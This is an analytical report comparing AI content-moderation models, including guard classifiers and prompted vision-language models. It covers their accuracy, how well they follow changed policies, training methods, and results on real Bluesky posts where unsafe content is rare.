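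A moderator gives Shieldstral a custom policy as a yes/no question, such as whether an image contains sexually explicit material. A separate field holds the context and how strict to be. Mistral's documentation for the model, *Shieldstral 1.0*, recommends asking one question per rule, or a single broad question with the categories listed in the separate field. The *Shieldstral* report uses only text to test how well the model adapts to new policies, so its image results don't show how well the model would follow a new rule about images.

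NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety has 4 billion parameters and is based on Google's Gemma 3-4B. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set in which NVIDIA's own annotators labelled the images. About 99% of those images are real photographs or text on a plain background. The developers added safe documents, charts and diagrams so that the model would not flag ordinary office material. They also generated synthetic examples of rare violations.

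Nemotron accepts a custom policy as free text and uses a built-in list of categories if none is given. It can either answer directly or reason first. Singh and colleagues report that reasoning did not consistently improve its F1 on custom policies, though a reviewer can inspect the reasoning.

SafeAtlas Guard, from researchers in Shanghai, comes in sizes from 2 to 8 billion parameters. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, reduced 238 million web and AI-generated pictures to about 747,000, from which they made 1.5 million training samples. Roughly 229,000 of the samples contain questions about the image alone, and the rest contain questions about a user's request or an AI system's response.

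Two prompted models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, labelled those images, and the team kept only the images on which the models agreed. For images, SafeAtlas Guard is therefore largely trained to reproduce the labels these two models agree on. Discarding disagreements probably makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many of the borderline images that are most useful for training a moderator. Wrong labels would remain wherever both models make the same mistake.

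Overall, the labels agreed only moderately well with human judgment. In a sample of 600 images, requests and responses, people chose the same safety level as the label, on a five-level scale, 52.5% of the time and came within one level 83.8% of the time. The trained 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people more often than its training labels did, at 59.8% and 91.7%. Training on many noisy labels can average out some of their errors.

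SafeAtlas Guard uses 15 fixed categories, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave other moderation policies to future work. A platform can change the score at which it flags an image, but the developers don't offer a way to write a new rule.

### Most of the comparisons are between guard models

Mistral tested Shieldstral on three image benchmarks. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Guard model | VLGuard | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard's test | Mean |
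|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 97.7 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 83.8 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 88.5 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 84.2 | 67.7 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 69.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 71.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 61.3 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.9 | 30.8 | 21.9 | 37.5 |

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) calls this result a new state of the art. It may be the state of the art among these guard models, but PerspectiveVision and the linear probes already had reported scores of 84.4 and 85.9 on UnsafeBench in 2024, on a test split of about the same size. They were trained on the rest of that benchmark, which gave them an advantage that a platform with its own labels would also have.

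The table includes no general-purpose VLM, so it can't show whether Shieldstral is better than a prompted model. *Shieldstral* reports that the base model flagged nothing before safety training, but that result was on text. The base model also had not been trained to follow instructions, so it isn't representative of a normal prompted VLM.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also compare their models only with other guards. On five tests of images with accompanying requests, the 8-billion-parameter SafeAtlas Guard averaged an F1 of 80.6%, compared with 78.3% for the best earlier guard.

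Singh and colleagues are the exception. On two benchmarks that combine images with text, Nemotron had an average F1 of 0.81 and Gemma 3-4B had 0.68. Gemma, a small general-purpose VLM with no safety fine-tuning, was the strongest model they compared with Nemotron on this task, ahead of the other models built for moderation. Nemotron's training added about 0.13 to Gemma's score.

Whether a guard's score is relevant to a particular use depends heavily on the benchmark. VLGuard, for example, comes from a project to make VLMs refuse harmful requests. According to *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), the dataset pairs each safe image with one harmless and one harmful instruction, and each unsafe image with a single instruction. A guard can therefore identify many of the unsafe samples from the text. This makes a high score on VLGuard more relevant to a chatbot that accepts images than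 to a photo-sharing site.

In tests by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Llama Guard 4's F1 was 97.0% on a set of harmful text prompts but 18.3% on LlavaGuard's images. By default, the model judges content by the categories it learned in training, but a moderator can replace them in the prompt, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* did.

As with ShieldGemma-2 on UnsafeBench, different teams get very different scores for the same guard on the same benchmark:

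| Guard model | Benchmark | F1 measured by Mistral | F1 measured by the SafeAtlas team |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | LlavaGuard's test | 81.4 | 75.6 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | VLGuard | 69.5 | 36.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | LlavaGuard's test | 70.0 | 43.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | VLGuard | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | LlavaGuard's test | 21.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | VLGuard | 59.9 | 63.9 |

The precision and recall that Helff and colleagues report for LlavaGuard-7B on their own test imply an F1 of about 90%, higher than either outside measurement. Mistral could not obtain some of that test's images, which may explain part of the disagreement there. Differences of 27 and 33 points are much larger than the gaps between the leading guards. The published scores for Shieldstral and SafeAtlas Guard on these two benchmarks are within four points of each other, too close to tell which guard is better.

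### How much labels add when the policy stays fixed

The gain from training on labeled images depends mostly on which prompted model is used for comparison. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's balanced accuracy by 30 points under LlavaGuard's policy. The older LLaVA had an F1 of 0.549 on all of UnsafeBench, while PerspectiveVision reached 0.844 on the test portion. Training on labeled images turned small open models of that generation from poor moderators into fairly good ones.

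The trained classifiers' advantage over the best commercial models of 2024 was smaller but still large. LlavaGuard-7B beat GPT-4o by 18 points in balanced accuracy, and PerspectiveVision beat GPT-4V by 0.127 in F1. Training required only a few thousand labelled images, and each LlavaGuard run took less than 20 GPU-hours.

Training on labels for the exact policy also seems to help more than training on general safety labels. LlavaGuard-7B is the best guard on its own test in both outside comparisons, although it does much worse on other benchmarks. Mistral found that it led Shieldstral by nine points, and the SafeAtlas team found that it led the 8-billion-parameter SafeAtlas Guard by four, even though it was trained on a tiny fraction of the amount of data used for either. Part of its lead may come from the prompts, if the other guards did not get LlavaGuard's full policy.

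Current prompted models have probably closed some of the gap, but none of these developers tested a leading general-purpose VLM from 2026 under a policy their classifier was trained on. The gap probably remains in some cases. Song and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was still 15 points less accurate than people when the answer depended on a policy's exact wording, and a model can also learn unwritten conventions from labels.

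A platform with a stable policy and several thousand reliable labels has good reason to try fine-tuning. Before deciding that the trained classifier is better, it should test a current prompted model on the same images, with every convention its labellers follow written into the prompt.

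## What happens when the policy changes

LlavaGuard beat GPT-4o under the policy it was trained on. A platform that changes its rules also needs to know how well such a classifier applies the new ones. Q16 and the other small classifiers don't take a policy as input, so rewriting the rules doesn't change their output. Most guard models accept a policy in the prompt, but they may not follow it. Prompted general-purpose models may not follow it either, because their training has already shaped what they treat as unsafe.

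### Trained classifiers on unfamiliar rules

Wang and colleagues ran several trained classifiers on OS Bench, a set of images they had generated to test CLUE. None of the classifiers had trained on labels for its 14 rules. Q16 and LAION's detector each had two versions, and the table gives the better one. The false positive rates are again calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
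|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 26.4% | 2% | 0.410 |
| Q16 | 32.0% | 10% | 0.449 |
| LAION's detector | 41.6% | 20% | 0.515 |
| LlavaGuard-34B, default prompt | 26.1% | 4% | 0.401 |
| LlavaGuard-34B, modified prompt | 24.3% | 5% | 0.377 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, no policy | 80.0% | 30% | 0.763 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, whole policy in one prompt | 80.0% | 47% | 0.705 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B with CLUE | 93.6% | 21% | 0.871 |

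This version of LlavaGuard is a fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.6-34B, so the last five rows all use the same underlying model. LlavaGuard missed about three quarters of the violations. Modifying its prompt, presumably to include the OS Bench rules, made the result slightly worse. The base model reached an F1 of 0.705 from the policy text alone.

The base model's 0.705 is weak evidence that it followed the policy, since it scored higher without a policy and flagging every image would give 0.67. Its accuracy with the policy was 66.6%, only about five points above LlavaGuard's 61.2%. LlavaGuard's errors were mostly images it should have flagged, while the base model's were mostly images it should have passed.

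The comparison also favours CLUE. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules in the form that CLUE needs and generated the images from those rules. The older classifiers never covered many of them. For example, about a fifth of the unsafe images break the three rules on uncovered genitalia, buttocks and breasts. A nudity detector that caught all of those images and flagged nothing else would have an F1 of only about 0.33, which is lower than the Stable Diffusion filter's score.

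LlavaGuard's default policy also permits ordinary affection, so passing a picture of two people touching on a bed is correct under its own rules. Wang and colleagues say they made the comparison mainly to show that these classifiers don't generalize beyond their training rules. The results support that claim, but they don't show how CLUE would compare with a classifier trained on a few thousand labels for the OS Bench rules.

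Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, tested LlavaGuard-34B on images that they had not made for their own method. They used six public datasets, each covering one kind of unsafe image, and aligned the category definitions with those of VisionHarm, their own dataset. The accuracies were:

| Dataset | LlavaGuard-34B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 92.1% | 93.2% |
| Cigarettes | 91.1% | 93.7% |
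| Violence | 21.0% | 87.2% |
| Gunmen | 12.7% | 72.1% |
| Weapons | 0.0% | 82.8% |
| Self-hanging | 0.0% | 71.7% |

Xu and colleagues describe the two zeros as failures on unseen categories, but LlavaGuard's policy covers both weapons and self-harm. It allows weapons in legal and safe contexts, so a model still applying that policy might well pass ordinary pictures of guns, but that wouldn't explain the zero on hanging. A score of exactly zero could also come from a mismatch between the category names in LlavaGuard's answers and those the test accepted. The large gaps on violence and gunmen are probably better evidence of poor generalization than the zeros.

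### The same images under five policies

A fairer test keeps the images fixed and changes only the policy. Piao, Yan and colleagues built SafeEditBench for this purpose (*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, 2026). They used an AI image editor to change only the offending region of unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. This gave 62 pairs of nearly identical images, so a model can't rely on the general look of a scene.

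People then labelled every image under five policies, which Google's Gemini had written:

- L1 permits hateful, shocking and adult content. It prohibits acts such as credible threats and fraud. Under L1, none of the images is unsafe.
- L2 prohibits glorifying violence or self-harm, gratuitous gore and leaks of private documents, but has no rule against sexual content.
- L3 resembles an ordinary platform's policy, with rules on nudity, incitement, medical misinformation, harassment and spam.
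- L4 also prohibits flaunting wealth and any health information that the state has not approved.
- L5 is a strict religious code that prohibits all nudity, tight clothing and kissing. Under L5, 59% of the images are unsafe.

Piao and colleagues say that L3 and L4 reflect widely accepted norms, though L4 reads more like the policy of an authoritarian state. The scores below are F1 in percent for L2 to L5 and accuracy for L1, because F1 is not meaningful when no image violates the policy.

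| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 48.7 |
| GLM-4V-9B, untuned | 0.0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 | 41.2 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 44.2 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 32.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 51.1 | 27.5 |
| Llama Guard | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 22.7 |

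The overall scores are not simple means of the five columns. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, the mean would be 49.3.

A model's score under a single policy can be misleading. A classifier that always answers "safe" gets 100 on L1, because every image there is safe, and 0 on the other policies, because it never catches a violation. Llama Guard's scores come close to this pattern. GLM-4V-9B flagged every image under L1 but got the highest L5 score in the table, where flagging every image would give an F1 of about 74.

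QwenGuard-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on LlavaGuard's data, was wrong on 84% of the images under L1. Only half of the images are unedited originals, so many of these errors must be on the harmless edited versions. Some errors may be answers that the test could not parse, since QwenGuard does not always follow the requested format. Piao and colleagues show it answering a multiple-choice question about traffic with a safety report.

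LlavaGuard-7B lost much less, scoring 4.5 points below untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B overall. But it was built on a different base model, LLaVA-OneVision, which Piao and colleagues did not test, so the gap can't show whether LlavaGuard's training hurt its performance.

### When the model's own idea of safety wins

The untuned models also did badly. None of the images broke the L1 policy, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged about half of them, for an accuracy of 47.5%. Most people would also consider half of the images unsafe.

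Its score of 20.6 on L2 would fit a model that caught seven unsafe images and made 54 errors. Few images were unsafe under L2, so most of those errors must have been false positives. (GLM-4V-9B's L2 score implies that fewer than one in ten images were unsafe, if it again flagged nearly everything.) The score is low partly because violations were rare, but flagging around half of the safe images is still a serious failure.

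Piao and colleagues attribute the poor results on unusual policies to a conflict between the written rules and what the model already treats as unsafe. The conflict can also make a model too lenient. On OS Bench, InternVL2-76B flagged only 9% of the images that broke the rule against kissing with teeth exposed, even though its prompt included the rule.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found something similar in text moderation. They tested how four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems treated slurs that the targeted communities had reclaimed. Only the systems with a policy in the prompt could be steered, and explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A moderator who reads only the explanation might therefore think the model had applied the new rule.

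### Measuring whether verdicts change with the rules

Song and colleagues measured this conflict in newer models with PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark of 2,000 questions about 265 images. Of those images, 262 are safe under some of the policies and unsafe under others. A bikini photograph, for example, is acceptable to a lingerie shop but not to a strict family service.

Their main measure is the policy shift score (PSS). For each image and type of risk, they take every pair of policies that require opposite verdicts. A model gets credit for a pair only if both of its verdicts are right:

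$$s = \frac{\text{pairs with both verdicts right}}{\text{all pairs that require opposite verdicts}}$$

The PSS is the average of $s$. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times and scores 0, while tossing a coin for each verdict would score about 25.

Half of the questions use the policies on which Song and colleagues trained their own guard, PolicyShiftGuard, and the other half use policies that it had not seen. The results, in percent, were:

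| Model | Accuracy, training policies | Accuracy, new policies | PSS, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 54.5 | 50.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untuned | 66.2 | 58.0 | 27.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 1.6 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 44.6 | 49.9 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1 | 53.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 72.1 |

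Llama Guard 4 accepts replacement categories, but in this test its verdicts almost never changed correctly when the rules changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored below random guessing. Gemini 3 Flash got both verdicts right for about half of the pairs, so a strong prompted model responds to the policy, though not reliably.

PolicyShiftGuard, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL model, had by far the highest PSS, which shows that a model trained on labels can still adapt when the policy changes. But its accuracy fell by 16 points on the new policies, and Gemini 3 Flash was eight points more accurate on them.

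Under one new policy, an identity-checking service accepts only pictures of identity documents or bank cards and blocks everything else, including landscapes and selfies. This reverses the usual privacy rule. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 92.0% of the privacy questions in that half, GPT-5.4 on 51.3% and PolicyShiftGuard-7B on 15.3%. PolicyShiftGuard-7B had been right 90.6% of the time on the privacy policies from its training. It seems to have learned to apply many variations of familiar rules, but not a rule that reverses one of them.

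The PSS probably doesn't capture most of this failure, because it compares policies for the same type of risk and the identity check is the only new policy on privacy.

### SafeGuard-VL

Piao and colleagues tried to train a more adaptable guard, SafeGuard-VL, in two stages. They began with about 100,000 unsafe images from the internet. Qwen2.5-VL captioned the images but tended to leave out explicit details. A more permissive model, Gemma 27B, then added the missing details while changing the captions as little as possible. Training Qwen2.5-VL on the new captions taught it to describe unsafe content, but not which images to block.

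The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The model received an image and a policy, and its reward depended on whether its verdict matched the image's label under that policy. The images came from LlavaGuard's training set.

The table shows F1 on UnsafeBench, the overall score on SafeEditBench, and the average score on four tests of general visual ability. Dashes mark scores that Piao and colleagues don't report.

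| Version | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| Trained on the original captions | 53.2 | – | 54.5 |
| Trained on captions with unsafe details | 67.0 | – | 53.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 72.2 | – | 53.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with edited pairs | – | 49.4 | – |
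| QwenGuard-7B | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |

The full method raised the UnsafeBench score by 30 points, and 25 of those came from the captions, which contain no policy. UnsafeBench applies the same policy throughout, so a model can score higher just by getting better at recognizing or reporting unsafe content.

On SafeEditBench, which does test changing policies, reinforcement learning on LlavaGuard's data alone lowered the score by three points. The best version, trained on images edited in the same way as the benchmark's, gained 0.7 points over the untuned model. With about 120 test images, such a small gain could easily be chance. Different versions scored 72.2 on UnsafeBench and 49.4 on SafeEditBench, so no single version has shown both gains.

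### Supervised training or reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. Piao and colleagues argue that this makes the model overfit to one policy, and that reinforcement learning preserves more of its flexibility. QwenGuard used the same data as the version trained only by reinforcement learning, but did much worse on every test except LlavaGuard's own, where it scored 84.6 against 71.8.

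They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one SafeEditBench policy at a time and tested it on all five:

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement, on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
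| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Supervised training on L1 produced a model that always answers "safe". This is an artificial case of overfitting, because every label under L1 is "safe" and the model could ignore both the image and the policy. Supervised training on L5 did far less damage, lowering the scores by seven points on L1 and one on L2 and raising them on L3 and L4.

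Reinforcement learning did less harm to the model's existing abilities, partly because it changed the model so little. Training on L5 with it raised the L5 score by only 2.5 points, compared with 14 for supervised training.

Song and colleagues got their best results with supervised training. Their first stage used full policies in random order, with random identifiers. The second used pairs of prompts with the same image, where one policy blocks the image and the other permits it. As well as the usual training on correct answers, they penalized the model unless its score for "unsafe" was clearly higher under the blocking policy:

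$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - [\,s(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{blocking}) - s(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{permitting})\,]\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $m$ is the required margin. The penalty is $m$ if the policy makes no difference to the score, and it falls to zero once the difference reaches $m$.

After the first stage, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 72.9 on PolicyShiftBench. Training on the pairs without this penalty lowered it to 59.2, and training with the penalty raised it to 76.9. So the benefit came from comparing the two policies directly, not from the extra examples alone.

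Reinforcement learning reached only 64.6, but Song and colleagues tried it only on a version that writes out its reasoning. That version was already weaker after supervised training, at 64.0. The comparison is therefore better evidence about reasoning than about the two training methods. PolicyShiftGuard-7B also scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench, well above SafeGuard-VL's best score of 49.4, so supervised training can improve adaptability if the policy varies across the training data.

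Xu and colleagues also relied on variety, writing six different question-and-answer pairs for each training image because a single standard pair made models overfit and stop following policies. Their 8-billion-parameter guard, SafeVision, performed about as well as GPT-4o on eight new categories after receiving a definition and four written examples. Some of these categories were not very new, since the training data already covered weapons, substance abuse and violence, so gambling and cults are better tests. The 2-billion-parameter version kept using its training categories even when given new definitions.

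Research on text guards suggests that reinforcement learning can overfit as well. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) found that heavy supervised training made a guard flag too many harmless requests. When the reinforcement learning that followed used harmless examples similar to those from the supervised stage, the guard earned nearly perfect rewards in training but did worse on harmless requests in testing. Adding harmless datasets that the guard had not seen before solved the problem.

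Several recent guards combine the two methods. *AdaGuard* (2026) and *RePolicy* (2026), which monitor AI agents, start with supervised training and then use reinforcement learning. AdaGuard trains on policies with 1 to 100 rules, while RePolicy reorders the policies and adds irrelevant ones during training. Adding policies to the training data may not be enough alone. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding them raised a guard's score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark from the same source as the added policies, but barely helped on two others.

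### Checking a model before changing the rules

Before relying on a new policy, a team can test whether it changes the model's verdicts. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) uses three kinds of prompt for text moderation: one without a policy, one with a permissive policy and one with a strict policy. The same method would also work for images. If the verdicts are nearly the same under all three, the written rules are having little effect.

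The team should then collect images whose correct verdict changes under the new rule and run each one under both the old and new policies. As in the PSS, an image should count as a success only if both verdicts are right. The test should include both newly allowed and newly prohibited images, because a model can fail on either kind.

A prompted model that fails on one rule may do better when the moderator asks about that rule separately, as CLUE does. A guard model that fails will probably need new training examples, ideally including the same images labeled under both the old and new policies.

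## Testing on real posts, where few are unsafe

Half of the images in OS Bench are unsafe, as are about 40% of those in UnsafeBench. The share is far smaller among ordinary uploads, so a moderator's precision is lower there even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same.

CLUE's best result shows how large the effect can be. With InternVL2-76B, Wang and colleagues measured a recall of 95.9%, and their published accuracy implies a false positive rate of about 6.3%. Suppose CLUE checked 1,000 images and 27 of them were unsafe, the same share as among random Bluesky posts. It would catch 26 of the 27 but also flag 61 of the 973 safe images. Only 26 of the 87 flagged images, or 30%, would be unsafe. In general,

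$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate. For CLUE's rates, this gives:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.76 |
| 2.7% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 13% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.03 |

If 2.7% of images are unsafe, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 2.7% for half of the flagged images to be unsafe, and to 0.3% for nine in ten to be. CLUE's rate might fall part of the way to these levels on real uploads without any changes to the method, because the safe images in OS Bench were meant to be borderline and most uploads are not. We would need to test it on real uploads to know how far the rate would fall.

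### The four groups of posts in ModerationBench

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, from September 2026, describes such a test. The researchers chose ModerationBench's four groups of about 1,000 posts as follows:

- **Random posts** come in equal numbers from each month between March and December 2025.
- **Moderated posts** are ones that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels that range from porn and self-harm to threats and rudeness.
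- **Look-alikes** are posts that Bluesky had not labelled but that resemble ones it had. The researchers computed embeddings for 40 million posts and took the closest unlabelled post to each moderated one.
- **Safe posts** come from 194 verified accounts of news outlets, universities, governments and similar organizations. The researchers first removed any post that Bluesky had labelled.

The models judged the text and images of each post together, and a post counted as unsafe if either broke the policy. Bluesky (2026) reports that only 235 million of the 1.41 billion posts in 2025, or one in six, contained photos, videos or other media. Much of the benchmark therefore tests text moderation. *ModerationBench*, which appears to be an earlier version of the dataset's documentation, lists 320 media files for the random posts and none for the safe ones. If the final version is similar, passing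 all the safe posts is little evidence of how a model treats harmless photographs.

### Results on random posts

With the full policy in the prompt, the results on random posts were:

| System | Unsafe posts caught, of 24 | Safe posts flagged, of 964 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
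| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 19 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The counts are calculated from the published rates, which fit 988 posts, 24 of them unsafe. The annotators had found 27 unsafe posts among the full 1,000. The 12 posts left out were probably videos, which the test did not cover.

Gemini and Gemma caught the same number of unsafe posts, so the gap between their F1 scores comes entirely from nine false positives. All four models flagged between 1% and 3% of the safe posts, a much lower rate than CLUE's on borderline images, but nearly half of Gemini's flags were still wrong.

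With so few unsafe posts, the recall figures are very uncertain. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1 - r)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of unsafe posts. For a recall of 0.67 on 24 posts, the margin is 0.19 either way, and with all 27 it would still be 0.18. Gemini's recall on posts like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85. The four prompted models caught between 14 and 16 posts, which is far too close to rank them by recall.

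The labels add more uncertainty. The annotators initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than they finally labelled unsafe. If they had labelled five of Gemini's 13 false positives unsafe, its F1 would have been 0.72 instead of 0.60.

### Why the scores on the other groups look better

Gemini's results varied a lot between groups. Its false positive rates below are estimates based on the published precision and recall. The last column gives the F1 score that flagging every post would get.

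| Group | Unsafe | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.4% | 67% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Look-alikes | 35% | 87% | about 12% | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Moderated posts | 83% | 97% | about 65% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Safe posts | 0% | – | 0% | – | – |

Gemini got its highest F1 on the moderated posts, but flagging every post would have scored almost as high. It flagged about two thirds of the moderated posts that the annotators considered safe. These are hard cases, since Bluesky had labelled all of them. On posts from universities and news outlets, Gemini had no false positives. A false positive rate therefore means little without a description of the safe images used to measure it.

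Recall also depends on where the unsafe posts come from. The moderated group contains only violations that Bluesky had already found, which are probably the more obvious ones. Gemini caught 97% of these but 67% of the unsafe posts among random posts, so a platform that tested it only on past removals would have overestimated its recall.

### How Bluesky's own system compares

Bluesky's F1 of 0.22 is based on three correct flags. The scoring left out three other unsafe posts, all of which Bluesky had labelled. Across all 1,000 random posts, Bluesky had labelled six of the 27 unsafe ones, which would have given it an F1 of 0.36.

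*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) breaks down what appear to be the same posts. Only ten of the 27 showed the kinds of harm that Bluesky labels automatically, mainly sexual images, gore and self-harm. Bluesky caught six of those ten and missed all of the other 17. However, its moderators apply labels such as "rude" and "threat" by hand, usually after a user reports a post, so they may never have seen those 17.

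The gap between Bluesky and the prompted models may therefore be small on images. Bluesky assigns its automated labels by comparing scores from Hive, a trained classifier, with fixed thresholds. That system's recall was 0.60 on the ten posts of the kind it was built to catch, close to Gemini's 0.67 on unsafe posts of every kind. But ten posts are too few to be sure, and the published results don't include Gemini's recall on unsafe images alone.

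Bluesky also allows adult content if its author labels it. The results don't separate these posts, so some of Bluesky's apparent misses may be images their authors had already labeled correctly.

The prompted models' higher overall recall is unlikely to be luck. Even if Gemini missed all three of the posts that Bluesky caught, it caught 16 that Bluesky missed, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But Gemini also flagged 13 safe posts while Bluesky flagged none, so a platform that hides posts automatically might reasonably prefer Bluesky's result.

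The annotators judged 35% of the look-alikes unsafe, so Bluesky does miss violations. But 35% is not its miss rate, because the researchers picked the look-alikes from 40 million posts as the ones most similar to known violations. Bluesky's recall on this group had to be zero, because the group included only posts Bluesky had not labelled.

Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues ran a narrower test on images. They took 336 single-image posts with automated labels and found the closest unlabelled post to each. They then ran these look-alikes through Hive and Bluesky's published rules. This set-up, which had reproduced 93% of the original labels, flagged 47 of the look-alikes. People judged 36 of the other 289 unsafe, or 11% of all the look-alikes. The true share of missed violations is probably higher, because some of the 47 may have been unsafe too. Even so, the result suggests that much of the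 35% in the larger group comes from text.

### What each part of the policy added

The researchers divided Bluesky's policy into three parts and tried four combinations of them. The label descriptions (242 words) name the kinds of harm. The reasons (1,574 words from Bluesky's community guidelines) explain what the rules are for and which expression they protect. The detailed rules (1,198 words) specify what each label covers.

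With only the label descriptions, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. Adding the reasons reduced flags for most models, though not for Gemma 3 or Mistral Small 3.2. Adding the detailed rules reduced them for every model. Using all three parts sometimes produced slightly more flags than using only the label descriptions and detailed rules, so the reasons seem to be the easiest part for a platform to shorten.

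The detailed rules probably helped because they list visible signs of a violation and common exceptions. For example, they count underwear showing above low-worn trousers as sexual and don't count swearing out of excitement as rude. On random posts, F1 depends heavily on avoiding false positives. If Gemma 4 had made 12 false positives instead of 22, its F1 would have risen from 0.52 to 0.62, even if it caught no more violations.

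The same additions made less difference on look-alikes and hardly any on moderated posts. A team that tested its prompts only on clear violations could easily conclude that the detailed rules weren't worth including.

### Written rules or past decisions

A model can also be shown examples of the platform's past decisions, though it is then no longer zero-shot. The researchers kept the label descriptions, left out the rest of the policy, and added ten posts per label and ten safe posts. They chose the examples at random, by taking the most typical posts for each label, or by finding the posts most similar to the one under review.

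Typical examples worked best. On random posts, they compare with the full written policy as follows:

| Model | F1 with the written policy | F1 with typical examples | Unsafe posts caught | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 | 16, then 16 | 13, then 14 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 16, then 22 | 22, then 48 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 14, then 21 | 31, then 56 |

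The last two columns give the count with the written policy first. Examples hardly changed Gemini's results, but they made the other two models much more sensitive. Gemma's F1 fell even though it caught all but two of the unsafe posts. If people review every flag, reviewing 70 posts to find 22 violations may be better than reviewing 38 to find 16.

Examples similar to the post being classified led to the most false positives, averaging 28.7% of random posts across ten models, compared with 13.6% for typical examples and 17.2% for randomly chosen ones. The researchers suspect that the models matched superficial features of the examples. A model may mistake a harmless joke for an insult, for instance, if the examples are insults that look similar.

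The choice of examples may have made this worse. The unsafe examples were based on Bluesky's decisions, but the models were scored against the annotators' labels. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues found that annotators agreed with all of Bluesky's porn labels in their sample but with only 51% of its "rude" labels, partly because they saw replies without the rest of the conversation. "Rude" accounted for 43% of the models' false positives across all the example tests. The safe examples came from organizations, so none showed an ordinary person's harmless post.

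The researchers also tested the open models differently, because the examples would not all fit into one prompt. They asked each model three separate questions about every post, covering sexual, graphic and hostile content, and flagged the post if any answer was "unsafe", so false alarms could add up.

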